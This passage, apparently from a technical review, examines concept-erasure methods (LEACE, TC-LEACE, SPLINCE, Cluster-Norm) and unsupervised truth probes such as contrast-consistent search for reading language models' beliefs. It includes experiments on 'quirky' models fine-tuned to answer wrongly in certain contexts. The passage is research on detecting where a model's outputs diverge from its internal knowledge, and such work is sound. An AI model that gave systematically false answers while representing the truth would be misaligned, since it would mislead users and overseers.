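In the 90% example, δ is v + 0.8u, so the direction that LEACE deletes contains a large part of the truth signal.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* contains a short proof that no choice of linear eraser can avoid this conflict. Take any linear score computed from the erased activations, and let m₁ be its average over true texts and m₀ its average over false ones. Suppose that the score is clean, in the sense that true texts average m₁ whether they end in "Yes" or "No", and false texts likewise average m₀. Then the averages by token are

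"Yes" texts: π₁m₁ + (1 − π₁)m₀

"No" texts: π₀m₁ + (1 − π₀)m₀

Their difference is (π₁ − π₀)(m₁ − m₀). Linear guardedness requires every linear score to have the same average for both tokens, so

(π₁ − π₀)(m₁ − m₀) = 0.

Either π₁ = π₀, so truth and the token are uncorrelated, or m₁ = m₀, so the score no longer separates true from false on average. If truth and the token are correlated and a linear truth signal survives, the eraser's guarantee implies that the signal must depend on the token among equally true texts, which is conditional leakage.

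The size of the problem is easy to see if T is 1 for true and −1 for false, Z is 1 for "Yes" and −1 for "No", and the activation is (T, Z). The only linear score that survives, apart from rescaling, is T − 0.8Z:

| Text | Share of texts | T | T − 0.8Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, "Yes" | 45% | 1 | 0.2 |
| True, "No" | 5% | 1 | 1.8 |
| False, "Yes" | 5% | −1 | −1.8 |
| False, "No" | 45% | −1 | −0.2 |

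The average score is zero for both tokens, as guardedness requires. But among true texts, the score still separates the two tokens, with "Yes" now scoring lower than "No". The gap between true "Yes" texts and false "No" texts has shrunk from 2 to 0.4, and these two groups supply 81% of the pairs that AUROC compares.

When activations are noisy, a smaller gap means more errors. Suppose a truth probe initially ignores the token and has an AUROC of 0.95. Suppose also that its scores are normally distributed with the same spread in all four groups. If erasure shifts the scores as in the table and changes nothing else, the AUROC for true "Yes" against false "No" falls to 0.63, and the overall AUROC falls to 0.69.

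Nonlinear erasure faces the same conflict. A perfect adversary would make the representation fully independent of a token correlated with truth. Applying the calculation to any function of the truth score, instead of the score itself, shows that the score would then depend on the token among true statements, false statements or both, unless the representation had lost all information about truth. Balancing the data removes the conflict but doesn't guarantee a clean representation, because contrast pairs still have the exclusive-or structure described earlier.

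### How much the truth label reveals

Truth alone can predict a correlated token, as the earlier 80% example showed, and this sets a baseline for any test of erasure. In the 90% example, suppose we draw one "Yes" text and one "No" text at random and score each by whether it is true. The "Yes" text scores higher when it is true and the "No" text is false, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The two texts tie with probability 0.18, and AUROC counts a tie as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. In general, it is ½ + |π₁ − π₀|/2, whether or not the dataset is balanced.

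A fresh token classifier with an AUROC above 0.90 must therefore be using information beyond truth. A lower score doesn't show that the token signal is gone, because erasure may have weakened the truth signal while leaving differences between tokens within each truth class. Testing within each truth class, as described earlier, avoids this problem.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* applied this test to CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as smiling or wearing earrings. It used 85 pairs of attributes, with one as the target and the other as the nuisance. The association |π₁ − π₀| ranged from 0 to 0.684 and was strongest between smiling and high cheekbones. The researchers fitted LEACE to embeddings (vectors that each represent a whole image) from four frozen image models, using photographs of one group of people. They then trained nuisance classifiers on a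 second group and tested them on a third.

| Nuisance classifier after LEACE | AUROC, averaged over pairs |
|---|---|
| Linear, on the eraser's own data | 0.500 |
| Linear, on new people | 0.538–0.554 |
| Nonlinear, on new people | 0.863–0.903 |
| Better of the two, given the target label and scored within each target class | 0.860–0.900 |

The ranges cover the four models. LEACE retained 91.5–97.3% of the conditional leakage in the original embeddings, measured by how far the last row's AUROC exceeds 0.5. Most of this leakage is nonlinear, which LEACE is not designed to remove. With embeddings from the image model CLIP, a linear classifier that also received the target label reached an AUROC of only 0.579, rising to 0.619 in the third of pairs with the strongest associations. The theorem explains only this smaller linear signal, which is also the part that matters for a linear probe.

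The loss of target signal was also modest for most pairs, because their associations were weak. LEACE lowered a linear target probe's AUROC by 0.011–0.014 through its effect on comparisons between images with different nuisance values. In the most strongly associated third of pairs, this part of the loss was 0.031–0.039. The researchers could predict this part to within about 0.003 on average using only measurements from before erasure. Someone considering LEACE for a truth probe could make the same calculation first.

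### Erasing within each truth class

Because of the theorem, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE) makes the nuisance averages equal within each target class instead of over the whole dataset. For a truth probe, it would compare "Yes" with "No" among true texts, and again among false texts. LEACE's formula then removes both differences, which requires deleting up to two directions instead of one. In the (T, Z) example, both differences are only in Z, so TC-LEACE deletes the token and keeps T.

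The researchers tested it on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The target was a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and the nuisance was a chest tube, which doctors often use to treat one. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, against 11% of those without, so the association was almost as strong as in the 90% example. The table gives AUROCs for their main image model:

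| What the classifier predicts | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, nonlinear | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, from the embedding alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within each diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within each diagnosis, linear | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

The diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886. After LEACE, the classifier given only the embedding scored 0.804, which is below that baseline, so comparing the two would have revealed no extra leakage. Comparing images within each diagnosis did reveal it. LEACE also produced the bias that the theorem predicts. Before LEACE, the linear probe could distinguish collapsed lungs from images with neither condition more easily when a tube was present. After LEACE, a tube made this harder, with an AUROC of about 0.61 with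 a tube and 0.81 without.

TC-LEACE recovered about three-quarters of the linear probe's loss without a detectable increase in overall conditional leakage for this model. It has several costs:

- It needs examples with labels for both the target and the nuisance, although it can then process new activations without either label.
- It needs enough exceptions to estimate a direction within each class. There were only about 100 X-rays with a tube and no collapsed lung in each fitting set, for vectors of 768 numbers, and a linear classifier detected tubes in that class slightly better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE.
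- It leaves the nuisance predictable through the target. In the 90% example, the surviving truth signal alone would still predict the token with an AUROC of 0.90.
- It doesn't protect against nonlinear classifiers.

The advantage also depends on a strong correlation. In the third of face-attribute pairs with the strongest association, TC-LEACE avoided about two-thirds of the loss from comparisons across nuisance groups, but it was slightly worse than LEACE in the weakest third. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement failed the planned statistical test after correction for multiple tests.

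A seemingly simpler alternative is to subtract the average "Yes" activation from the activation of every "Yes" text, and the average "No" activation from that of every "No" text. In the example, this changes the first coordinate from T to T − 0.8Z, so a coordinate that previously contained only truth now also depends on the token. With the X-rays, the corresponding method made tubes easier to detect within each diagnosis than they were in the original embeddings, raising a nonlinear classifier's AUROC by between 0.066 and 0.142, depending on the image model.

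### Preserving the covariance with truth

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proposes SPLINCE, which keeps LEACE's guarantee and also preserves the activations' exact covariance with the target. It does this with an oblique projection, which removes the nuisance direction at an angle chosen to leave that covariance unchanged.

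This sounds like a solution to the loss of truth information, but the theorem still applies. In the example, SPLINCE gives

(T, Z) → [(T − 0.8Z) / 0.36] · (1, 0.8).

Dividing by 0.36 restores the covariance with truth by scaling up the surviving score. That score still depends on the token, so true "Yes" texts remain much closer to false "No" texts than true "No" texts are to false "Yes" texts. The scaling moves a true "No" text from (1, −1) to (5, 4), so preserving the covariance can require a large change to some activations.

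For a nuisance with two values, SPLINCE deletes the same direction as LEACE. Holstege and colleagues proved that a linear probe refitted without regularisation therefore gives the same predictions after either method, as with mean projection. On the X-rays, the AUROCs of refitted linear classifiers differed by at most 0.009. SPLINCE could still help when a later classifier stays fixed, or when regularisation penalises the large weights needed to use a small truth signal. It can't be applied when the activations' covariances with truth and the token point in the same direction, because it would have to both preserve and delete that direction.

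### From images to truth probes

The experiments in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* used image embeddings, so their leakage figures are weak evidence of how much token information LEACE would leave in a language model. Kumar and colleagues used text, but their targets were labels such as contradiction and sentiment, not truth. The algebra applies to any vectors with two binary labels, including a language model's. A truth probe fitted after LEACE on correlated data therefore can't be both informative about truth and free of the nuisance signal within each truth class.

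Unlike the hospital, researchers who write their own contrast pairs can choose questions so that "Yes" and "No" are right equally often, which removes the conflict before any erasure. This may be harder with an existing benchmark, since a cue such as negation can be a natural part of a correct answer. TC-LEACE is then worth considering, but in the 90% example researchers would have only ten true "No" texts and ten false "Yes" texts from which to estimate the token's effect. If all true texts ended in "Yes" and all false ones in "No", they would have none. Fitting TC-LEACE also requires truth labels, so researchers should fit it only on the probe's training data.

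An imbalance during erasure can also make the probe's later scores misleading. In the example with noisy activations, the probe's AUROC after erasure was 0.69 when "Yes" was right for 90% of the questions. The same probe would score 0.88 if "Yes" and "No" were right equally often, and 0.99 if "No" were right for 90%. These differences come entirely from the bias against "Yes" that erasure introduced. Reporting separate AUROCs for true "Yes" against false "No" (0.63) and true "No" against false "Yes" (over 0.99) would reveal this bias.

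## Has removing the answer token made belief probes more reliable?

Balanced contrast pairs let researchers erase the answer token while keeping a separate truth direction. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), one of the best-known methods for finding a model's beliefs, has included a simple form of this erasure since 2022. Because CCS learns without truth labels, a probe that detected only the token would satisfy its training objective perfectly if the token were not erased. But after erasure removes the token's average effect, CCS can still learn to detect an irrelevant word, and later methods with better erasers have brought only small or narrow improvements.

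### Contrast-consistent search

People can't supply truth labels for questions they can't answer. CCS, which *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* introduced, replaces the labels with a consistency requirement. If "Yes" is the right answer to a question, "No" is wrong, so a truth probe's probabilities for the two copies of the question should add up to 1. Let p⁺ be the probability the probe gives to the copy ending in "Yes", and p⁻ the probability it gives to the copy ending in "No". The loss for one question is

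L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalises inconsistency. The second penalises a lack of confidence, since a probe that always gave 0.5 would be perfectly consistent.

| Probe | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly sure the answer is "Yes" | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Always gives 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Detects the word "Yes" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

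The last row shows why CCS has to deal with the answer token. A probe that detects "Yes" has a loss of zero on every question, whatever the right answer is. The researchers therefore subtracted the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" copy and the average "No" activation from every "No" copy:

h⁺ → h⁺ − μ⁺ and h⁻ → h⁻ − μ⁻.

Both groups then average zero, so on that data no linear probe can predict the token from the activations better than a constant guess. The subtraction mixes the token into the truth signal when the two are correlated, as happened with the chest X-rays, but the CCS researchers had balanced their labels.

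CCS answers a question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. The loss is the same if the probe swaps true and false, so the researchers scored both readings against the labels and kept the better one. Reported accuracies for CCS therefore can't fall below 50%.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS, a probe trained without labels, answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers, adjusted so that each option came up equally often, were right 67.2% of the time, and a logistic regression trained on truth labels reached 83.7%. In another test, putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt cut UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. So CCS can recover correct answers that the model doesn't give.

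Subtracting the averages matters far less for probes trained with labels. The logistic regression here took the activations of both copies, joined into one vector. Each vector has a "Yes" half and a "No" half, so the subtraction shifts every vector by the same amount, and the probe's constant term can absorb the shift. A difference-in-means probe doesn't change either if half the true texts and half the false ones end in "Yes", because the token's average effect then cancels when the probe subtracts one group's average from the other's.

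### A truth table for contrast pairs

Truth, the answer token and the right answer have the exclusive-or structure described earlier. Let A be 1 if the text ends in "Yes" and −1 if it ends in "No", and let C be 1 if the right answer is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No". Truth is then T = A·C, which is 1 when the text ends in the right answer and −1 when it doesn't.

Now suppose that a researcher adds the word "Banana" to both copies of half the questions and "Shed" to both copies of the rest. Let D be 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". The product X = A·D has exactly the same form as truth. In the table, each pair of rows is one contrast pair:

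| Right answer (C) | Added word (D) | Answer token (A) | Truth (T = A·C) | Token times word (X = A·D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

C and D are the same in both copies of a question. A probe that reads either one gives both copies the same probability, which the loss penalises. The other three columns change sign between the copies, so a probe that reads any of them can have a loss near zero.

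Subtracting the averages removes A, which averages 1 over the "Yes" rows and −1 over the "No" rows. But T and X average zero in both sets of rows, so they are unchanged, and a probe can reach the same loss by reading either one. A probe that reads X will classify each question by whether the added word was "Banana".

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that for any yes/no property of the questions, some probe has the lowest possible CCS loss and answers according to that property. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can compute such answers from real activations, or that training would find such a probe, so the Google DeepMind researchers tested this directly.

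### Banana and shed

The researchers gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. One copy of each prompt described the review as "positive" and the other as "negative", with these words replacing "Yes" and "No". In the altered version, a random half of the prompts ended in "Banana" and the rest in "Shed". They subtracted the average activation for each answer word, equalised the scale, and trained CCS from 50 random starting points. They also tried two simpler methods that need no labels. One finds the principal component, the axis along which the differences between paired activations vary most. The other, k-means, sorts the data into two clusters.

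All three unsupervised methods classified the reviews well with the ordinary prompts. With the added words, their accuracy on the reviews fell to about 50%. The principal-component method and k-means separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy. Logistic regression with truth labels still worked, so the activations still contained the sentiment of the review.

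Real datasets are unlikely to have "Banana" added at random, so the researchers also tried a more natural distraction. The prompt said that an expert called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. The label-free methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment. The researchers point out that the probe may only detect whether the word attributed to Alice matches the answer word, which is the same product as before with Alice's word in place of "Banana". This is a simpler explanation than the probe having found a representation of what Alice believes.

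A third experiment left the opinion implicit. The examples in the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when a text was about a company, and almost half the CCS probes then predicted the answer she would have given about companies. This result is less secure, because CCS kept its high accuracy when Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on three other models in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*.

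### Do language models represent exclusive-ors?

The banana result is puzzling at first. The added word is the same in both copies, so a probe that detects the word itself has a high loss. CCS can succeed only if the model's activations contain a direction for the product of the word and the answer token, and a language model has no obvious use for that product.

Laurito and colleagues point to evidence from Samuel Marks that such directions exist. Marks, who had worked with Tegmark on truth directions, set out to disprove the claim. He took 1,500 statements about the locations of cities and 1,500 negated ones, put "Alice:" before half of them and "Bob:" before the rest, and recorded LLaMA-2-13B's activations at the final full stop. He then trained linear probes to detect the name, the negation, the truth of the statement, and the exclusive-or of each pair. The exclusive-or probes were almost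 perfectly accurate, even the one for name and negation, a combination with no natural meaning. Results were similar for text ending in "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

He also repeated the CCS subtraction, using the averages of the negated and unnegated statements. Linear probes could no longer detect negation, as the theory predicts, but they could still detect the exclusive-or of negation with the name and with truth.

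The right baseline for these probes is 75%, for the same reason as in the earlier four-point example. Marks used this baseline to test whether exclusive-ors appear by accident in any large network. He shuffled the entries within each of the model's weight matrices, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps the same numbers. Probes could still detect the name and the negation in the shuffled model, but the exclusive-or probe did no better than 75%. Training must therefore have created the exclusive-or direction, though Marks could not establish why.

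A partial replication by another researcher found a weaker effect. It used a different model and tested the exclusive-or of a name and the sentiment of an Amazon review. Probes detected each attribute with over 90% accuracy, but their accuracy on the exclusive-or was at most 75% at any layer, no better than the baseline. The researcher called the result preliminary, and the setup wasn't quite the same, but it suggests that models don't represent every exclusive-or linearly.

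The evidence is stronger when the exclusive-or is useful. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, gave Llama-2-7B four versions of each statement about a city, with the right or wrong country and with or without a negation. They found three directions at right angles. One separated true statements from false ones, another showed whether the statement would be true without any negation, and the third showed whether it contained a negation. A statement's truth is the exclusive-or of the other two attributes, and is useful for a model to compute.

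If models represented all exclusive-ors as strongly as the attributes themselves, linear probes would hardly ever work on new kinds of data. Suppose one coordinate of the activation is T, the truth of the statement, and another is s·T·B, where B is 1 for "Alice:" and −1 for "Bob:". A difference-in-means probe trained only on "Alice:" statements can't tell the two coordinates apart, so it weights them in proportion to 1 and s. The score it gives to a new statement is

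T·(1 + s²B).

On "Bob:" statements the score is T·(1 − s²). At s = 1 the score is zero for every statement, so the probe is useless. At s = 0.5 the score is 0.75T, compared with 1.25T on the training statements, so the probe still gets the sign right but with a smaller margin.

Rohin Shah, one of the researchers behind the banana experiment, thinks that s is usually small. A feature is more salient when activations vary more along it, and he expects the attributes a model relies on to be more salient than combinations that arise as by-products. Marks's own results fit this reply. A truth probe trained on "Alice:" statements worked on "Bob:" statements. The negation was on the first principal component and the name on the third, while their exclusive-or appeared only from about the sixth onwards. Truth can be salient even though it has the form of an exclusive-or, because the model uses it.

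Erasing the token removes some of this protection. In the truth table, X equals A in all the "Banana" rows and −A in all the "Shed" rows. After the subtraction, a linear classifier trained only on "Banana" prompts could still read the token perfectly from X, but it would then get every "Shed" prompt wrong. Shah predicted this reversal for a classifier trained on one added word and tested on the other. Without the subtraction, he expected the classifier to use the token's own stronger signal and transfer well.

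### The strongest direction wins

Since truth (T) and the distraction (X) fit the loss equally well, their relative strength largely decides which one CCS finds. Suppose T shifts an activation by 1 along one direction and X shifts it by 2 along another. A probe with weights of length 1 gives the two copies probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 if it reads T, or 0.88 and 0.12 if it reads X. Both pairs are consistent, but the confidence term is 0.072 for T and 0.014 for X. Longer weights would reduce both losses, but early in training the stronger direction still reduces the loss more.

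Schouten and Bloem tested the role of each term by training CCS with only one of them at a time. The table gives average accuracies over 30 random starts, using Llama-2-7B:

| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| Cities | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
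| Film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

The consistency requirement was the rationale for CCS, but CCS works almost as well without it. Most of its performance comes from the confidence term, which pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. On the film reviews, probes trained with this term alone had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the first principal component. Schouten and Bloem suggest that favouring these directions often helps because researchers construct contrast pairs to differ in truth, so truth is often among the directions with the most variation.

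Removing the answer token isn't always enough to make a belief probe reliable. COPA is a dataset of questions that describe an event and ask which of two choices is the more likely cause or effect, with "1" or "2" as the answer token. CCS averaged only 59% on it. Schouten and Bloem replaced CCS with a calculation that returns a ranked list of candidate directions. They looked at the texts that scored highest on the first direction and found that it tracked whether the selected choice was unpleasant ("His guests went hungry") or pleasant ("His guests were gracious"). The second direction predicted truth with 70% accuracy, slightly above the best CCS run. The sentiment of the selected choice depends on both the answer token and which of the choices is unpleasant, so it has the same form as X. Because nobody planted this distraction, it is better evidence of a practical problem than the planted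 word "Banana".

Schouten and Bloem's list can also help identify when CCS may be unreliable. CCS was usually reliable when one direction stood out from the rest, but its accuracy varied a lot between random starts when several were about equally strong.

CCS has done poorly in more recent comparisons. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), it scored 67.0% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 63.0% on TruthfulQA, even though the researchers picked its best layer and the more accurate of the two ways to read its output. A newer method that also learns without truth labels scored 77.0% and 90.9%. On TruthfulQA, CCS also did worse than Namjoo and colleagues' surface-feature classifier, although that classifier was trained on labels and the two studies may have used different versions of the benchmark.

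### Replacing the subtraction with LEACE

Subtracting averages is a crude way to erase a signal, so a better method might help. The best place to check is a benchmark of models trained to give wrong answers in certain contexts. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 tasks. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, the answer treated as correct in "Bob" prompts has a first digit that is one too high.

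In the main test, researchers train a probe on the easiest quarter of the questions, with "Alice" in the prompt, and apply it to the hardest quarter, with "Bob". The probe should keep working if it tracks truth and fail if it tracks the model's output. Mallen and colleagues scored each probe by how much of the gap between a floor and a ceiling it recovered. The floor is the average AUROC of a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers (0.53), and the ceiling is that of a probe trained on true answers in Alice's prompts (0.87).

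For CCS and the principal-component method, they used LEACE to remove linear information about the answer token. They compared these with logistic regression on contrast pairs and with logistic regression on the last token of the prompt, before any answer appears. The first results column covers all the models, and the others show what happened in Mistral 7B when the wording of the prompts varied:

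| Probe | All models, one wording | Mistral, one wording | Mistral, mixed wordings | Mistral, mixed wordings in a standard frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, prompt only | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Logistic regression, contrast pairs | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| CCS with LEACE | 0.54 | 0.67 | −0.01 | 0.52 |
| Principal component with LEACE | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.64 |

Both label-free methods recovered over half of the gap with a single wording, so they find something that generalises. But when the wording varied, they recovered almost nothing, despite the erasure. The change barely affected the labelled probes. Putting the varied text inside a standard frame, which ended with a question about whether the statement was factually correct, reversed most of the loss. Mallen and colleagues didn't establish the cause. One plausible explanation is that the token's effect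 on the activations depends on the wording. LEACE removes the average effect, but the variation around that average would remain, and it has the same form as X.

Training on all the questions made two methods that need no labels perform worse, although being able to do so should be their main advantage. When Mallen and colleagues included the hard questions and Bob's prompts in the training data, the share of the gap recovered fell from 0.54 to 0.15 for CCS and to 0.36 for the principal-component method.

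The prompt-only probe avoids the answer token by reading the activation before that token appears. That activation may still reflect the answer the model is about to give, which is one reason to randomise the answer code, as Jayabahu did. Even so, the prompt-only probe recovered more of the gap than either probe that used erasure.

EleutherAI, a research organisation that took part in both LEACE and the quirky models, went a step further with a method called VINC-S. It uses several paraphrases of each question and applies LEACE to two labels, which copy of the pair an activation comes from and which paraphrase the researchers used. It then looks for a direction w of length 1 that maximises a weighted sum of four quantities:

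- **Variance:** how much the scores vary between questions.
- **Invariance:** how little they vary between paraphrases of the same question.
- **Negative covariance:** how strongly the score of one copy falls as the score of the other rises.
- **Supervision:** how far apart the average scores of labelled true and false statements are.

Each quantity has the form wᵀMw for some matrix M, so the best w is the top eigenvector of the weighted sum of the four matrices. The calculation needs no random starts, unlike CCS. With only the supervision term, it gives the difference-in-means probe, and with equal weights on variance and negative covariance it gives the principal-component method. The second equivalence follows from the identity

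Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2Cov(a, b),

since a direction along which the difference between copies varies most is one with high variance in each copy and negative covariance between them.

The extra terms hardly helped. On the test from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones, averaged over all layers with standard frames, the best settings had an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.63 for difference-in-means and 0.611 for the principal-component method. Even this small lead may be partly luck, because 0.648 is the best result from the many combinations of weights EleutherAI tried. The team describes the project as largely unsuccessful. It was surprised to find that the variance term was valuable and that the negative-covariance term, which represents logical consistency, made results worse on average across all layers. This agrees well with Schouten and Bloem's later finding about the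 two parts of the CCS loss.

None of these numbers measures the effect of erasure. EleutherAI reports no run without LEACE, and Mallen and colleagues report none for their two label-free probes. The 0.018 advantage over difference-in-means comes from the choice of terms, not from removing the answer token.

The way EleutherAI scored its probes also makes erasure less important. For each question, it subtracted the score of the "No" copy from that of the "Yes" copy. Suppose that a probe's score is tT + aA, where t and a are the strengths of truth and the token. The difference between the copies is then

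2tC + 2a.

The token adds the same 2a to every question's score, so it doesn't change the ranking or the AUROC. Taking the difference removes a constant token effect without an eraser, and EleutherAI found that this step was often necessary for good results. LEACE can then affect the results only by changing which direction the method selects.

### Erasing the token within clusters

Based on the truth table, a more targeted repair would be to subtract the averages for "Yes" and "No" separately within the "Banana" questions and within the "Shed" questions. X averages to zero over the whole dataset because it equals A for some questions and −A for others. Among the "Banana" questions, though, X always equals A, so subtracting the averages within that group would remove it, and the same is true of the "Shed" questions. The truth signal would remain because each group contains some questions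 whose right answer is "Yes" and some whose right answer is "No".

Cluster-Norm works this way, except that the groups are not known in advance. To find them, Laurito and colleagues average the two activations in each contrast pair and cluster the results. Averaging cancels everything that changes sign between the copies, including A, T and X, while the added word remains and can form clusters. Within each cluster, they subtract the average and equalise the scale separately for each answer, then train a probe as usual. At test time they use the ordinary subtraction, because new questions may not belong to any of the clusters.

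They tested it on Mistral-7B with distractions modelled on those in the DeepMind experiments. The table gives average accuracies. Many statements in the last dataset rely on common misconceptions.

| Dataset | Probe | Ordinary subtraction | Cluster-Norm | Logistic regression with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Reviews with random words | Principal component | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
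| Reviews with Alice's opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Reviews with Alice's opinion | Principal component | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Misconceptions, plain prompt | CCS | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Misconceptions, plain prompt | Principal component | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Misconceptions, Professor Smith prompt | CCS | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Misconceptions, Professor Smith prompt | Principal component | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

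The first two rows are the clearest evidence that better removal can improve a belief probe, because the model, prompts and training objective are the same in both columns and only the normalisation changes. The gain also supports the exclusive-or explanation, since grouping the questions by the added word should remove X but wouldn't obviously help otherwise. Even with Cluster-Norm, both methods performed well below a probe trained with labels.

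Cluster-Norm did not change the effect of prompt wording. CCS was about ten points more accurate when the prompt mentioned Professor Smith, with or without Cluster-Norm. Laurito and colleagues expected this, since the wording is the same for every question within each experiment, so there are no groups to separate. They suggest that the prompt changes whose knowledge the model represents, which no normalisation can fix.

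Clustering could itself cause the truth signal to be deleted, because averaging the two copies hides T but not C, the right answer to the question. A review's sentiment, for example, is the same in both copies. If positive reviews formed one cluster and negative reviews another, truth would equal A throughout the first cluster and −A throughout the second, and Cluster-Norm would delete it just as it deletes X. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires the average of a pair to contain no information related to knowledge, and say that this seems to hold in practice. Their results suggest that sentiment didn't dominate the clusters in their experiments. It could do so in a dataset where the right answer is the most obvious difference between questions, and a researcher without truth labels couldn't easily notice.

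### Would adversarial training do better?

Searches of recent preprints found no study that trained an adversary to hide answer-token identity before fitting a truth probe. The closest case is an experiment in *You Only Pass Once* (2026), which trains a map on a frozen language model's activations so that it can answer a question or abstain in a single pass. In a 1.5-billion-parameter version, the researchers added a classifier with gradient reversal to make activations from the training domain indistinguishable from those for HellaSwag, a benchmark about completing descriptions of everyday events, but this didn't help. The adversary targeted subject matter rather than the answer token, so the result provides little evidence about whether removing the token would make probes more reliable.

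The truth table gives a reason to expect little from removing the answer token, at least for probes trained without labels. Suppose that adversarial training succeeds completely and produces a representation g that contains only T and X. Each of the four combinations of T and X occurs once among the "Yes" rows and once among the "No" rows, so g is independent of the token and no adversary could predict the token from it. But g still contains the distraction at full strength, and CCS would be as likely to find it as before.

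If g also contained the added word, D, a nonlinear adversary could recover the token by multiplying X by D, and would then push the encoder to drop one of the two. It would also push the encoder to drop either T or C, because their product gives the token too, and nothing in the adversary's objective favors keeping T. A task head trained on truth labels would favor keeping T, but with labels, an ordinary logistic regression already ignored "Banana" and Alice's opinion without an adversary.

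Hiding the token also doesn't remove truth signals that are specific to one kind of text. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) uses iterative nullspace projection to delete the directions that separate true from false across all its domains. Probes trained on what remained were still accurate within a single domain, but close to chance on the others. A probe can therefore rely on a signal that tracks truth in its training data but is useless elsewhere, even when the answer token plays no part.

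Adversarial removal could still be worth trying for a labelled probe with hidden layers, which can rely on a nonlinear token signal when its training data are limited. A fair test would fit the same probe to the same contrast pairs four times: with no removal, with the averages subtracted, with LEACE, and with an adversarially trained map. The test questions should include distractions absent from training. Researchers should score each copy in a pair separately as well as taking the difference between the two, because any constant token effect left after removal cancels out in the difference.

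## How much does leftover leakage change a probe's score?

A newly trained classifier can often recover a nuisance signal after erasure, but the leftover signal harms a truth probe only if the probe's score depends on it. The best argument for linear erasure is that a linear probe can't detect a signal that remains only in nonlinear form. LEACE also guarantees that, on the texts used to fit the eraser, any linear probe has the same average score for "Yes" as for "No".

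Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, extend this defence from average scores to verdicts. Suppose that "Yes" and "No" are equally common, and that no linear classifier predicts the token with an accuracy above ½ + ε. A truth probe's verdict can itself serve as a guess at the token, with "true" read as "Yes" and "false" as "No". The accuracy of this guess is

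½ + ½ [P(verdict true | Yes) − P(verdict true | No)].

The probe is a linear classifier, so its accuracy at guessing the token can't exceed ½ + ε, and the two probabilities differ by at most 2ε. If the best linear token classifier is right 52% of the time, the rates at which the probe calls "Yes" and "No" texts true differ by at most 4 percentage points.

LEACE's guarantee applies to loss rather than accuracy, so researchers have to measure ε. In the earlier example where a classifier got seven of eight texts right after LEACE, ε is 0.375 and the bound is 75 points, which is too large to be useful. The leak was much smaller on a real dataset of biographies. After R-LACE removed gender from the activations, linear classifiers predicted gender at most 2 points better than always guessing the more common one. Classifiers trained to distinguish 15 pairs of professions revealed far less about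 gender than the original activations did.

### Where the defence stops

Equal averages over all "Yes" and all "No" texts can hide opposite differences among the true and the false ones. This is unavoidable for an informative linear probe when truth and the token are correlated, but it can also happen in a balanced set. Let T be truth and C the right answer to the question, as in the truth table for contrast pairs, and suppose that a probe's score is T + 0.5C:

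| Text | T | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, "Yes" | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| True, "No" | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| False, "Yes" | −1 | −1 | −1.5 |
| False, "No" | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |

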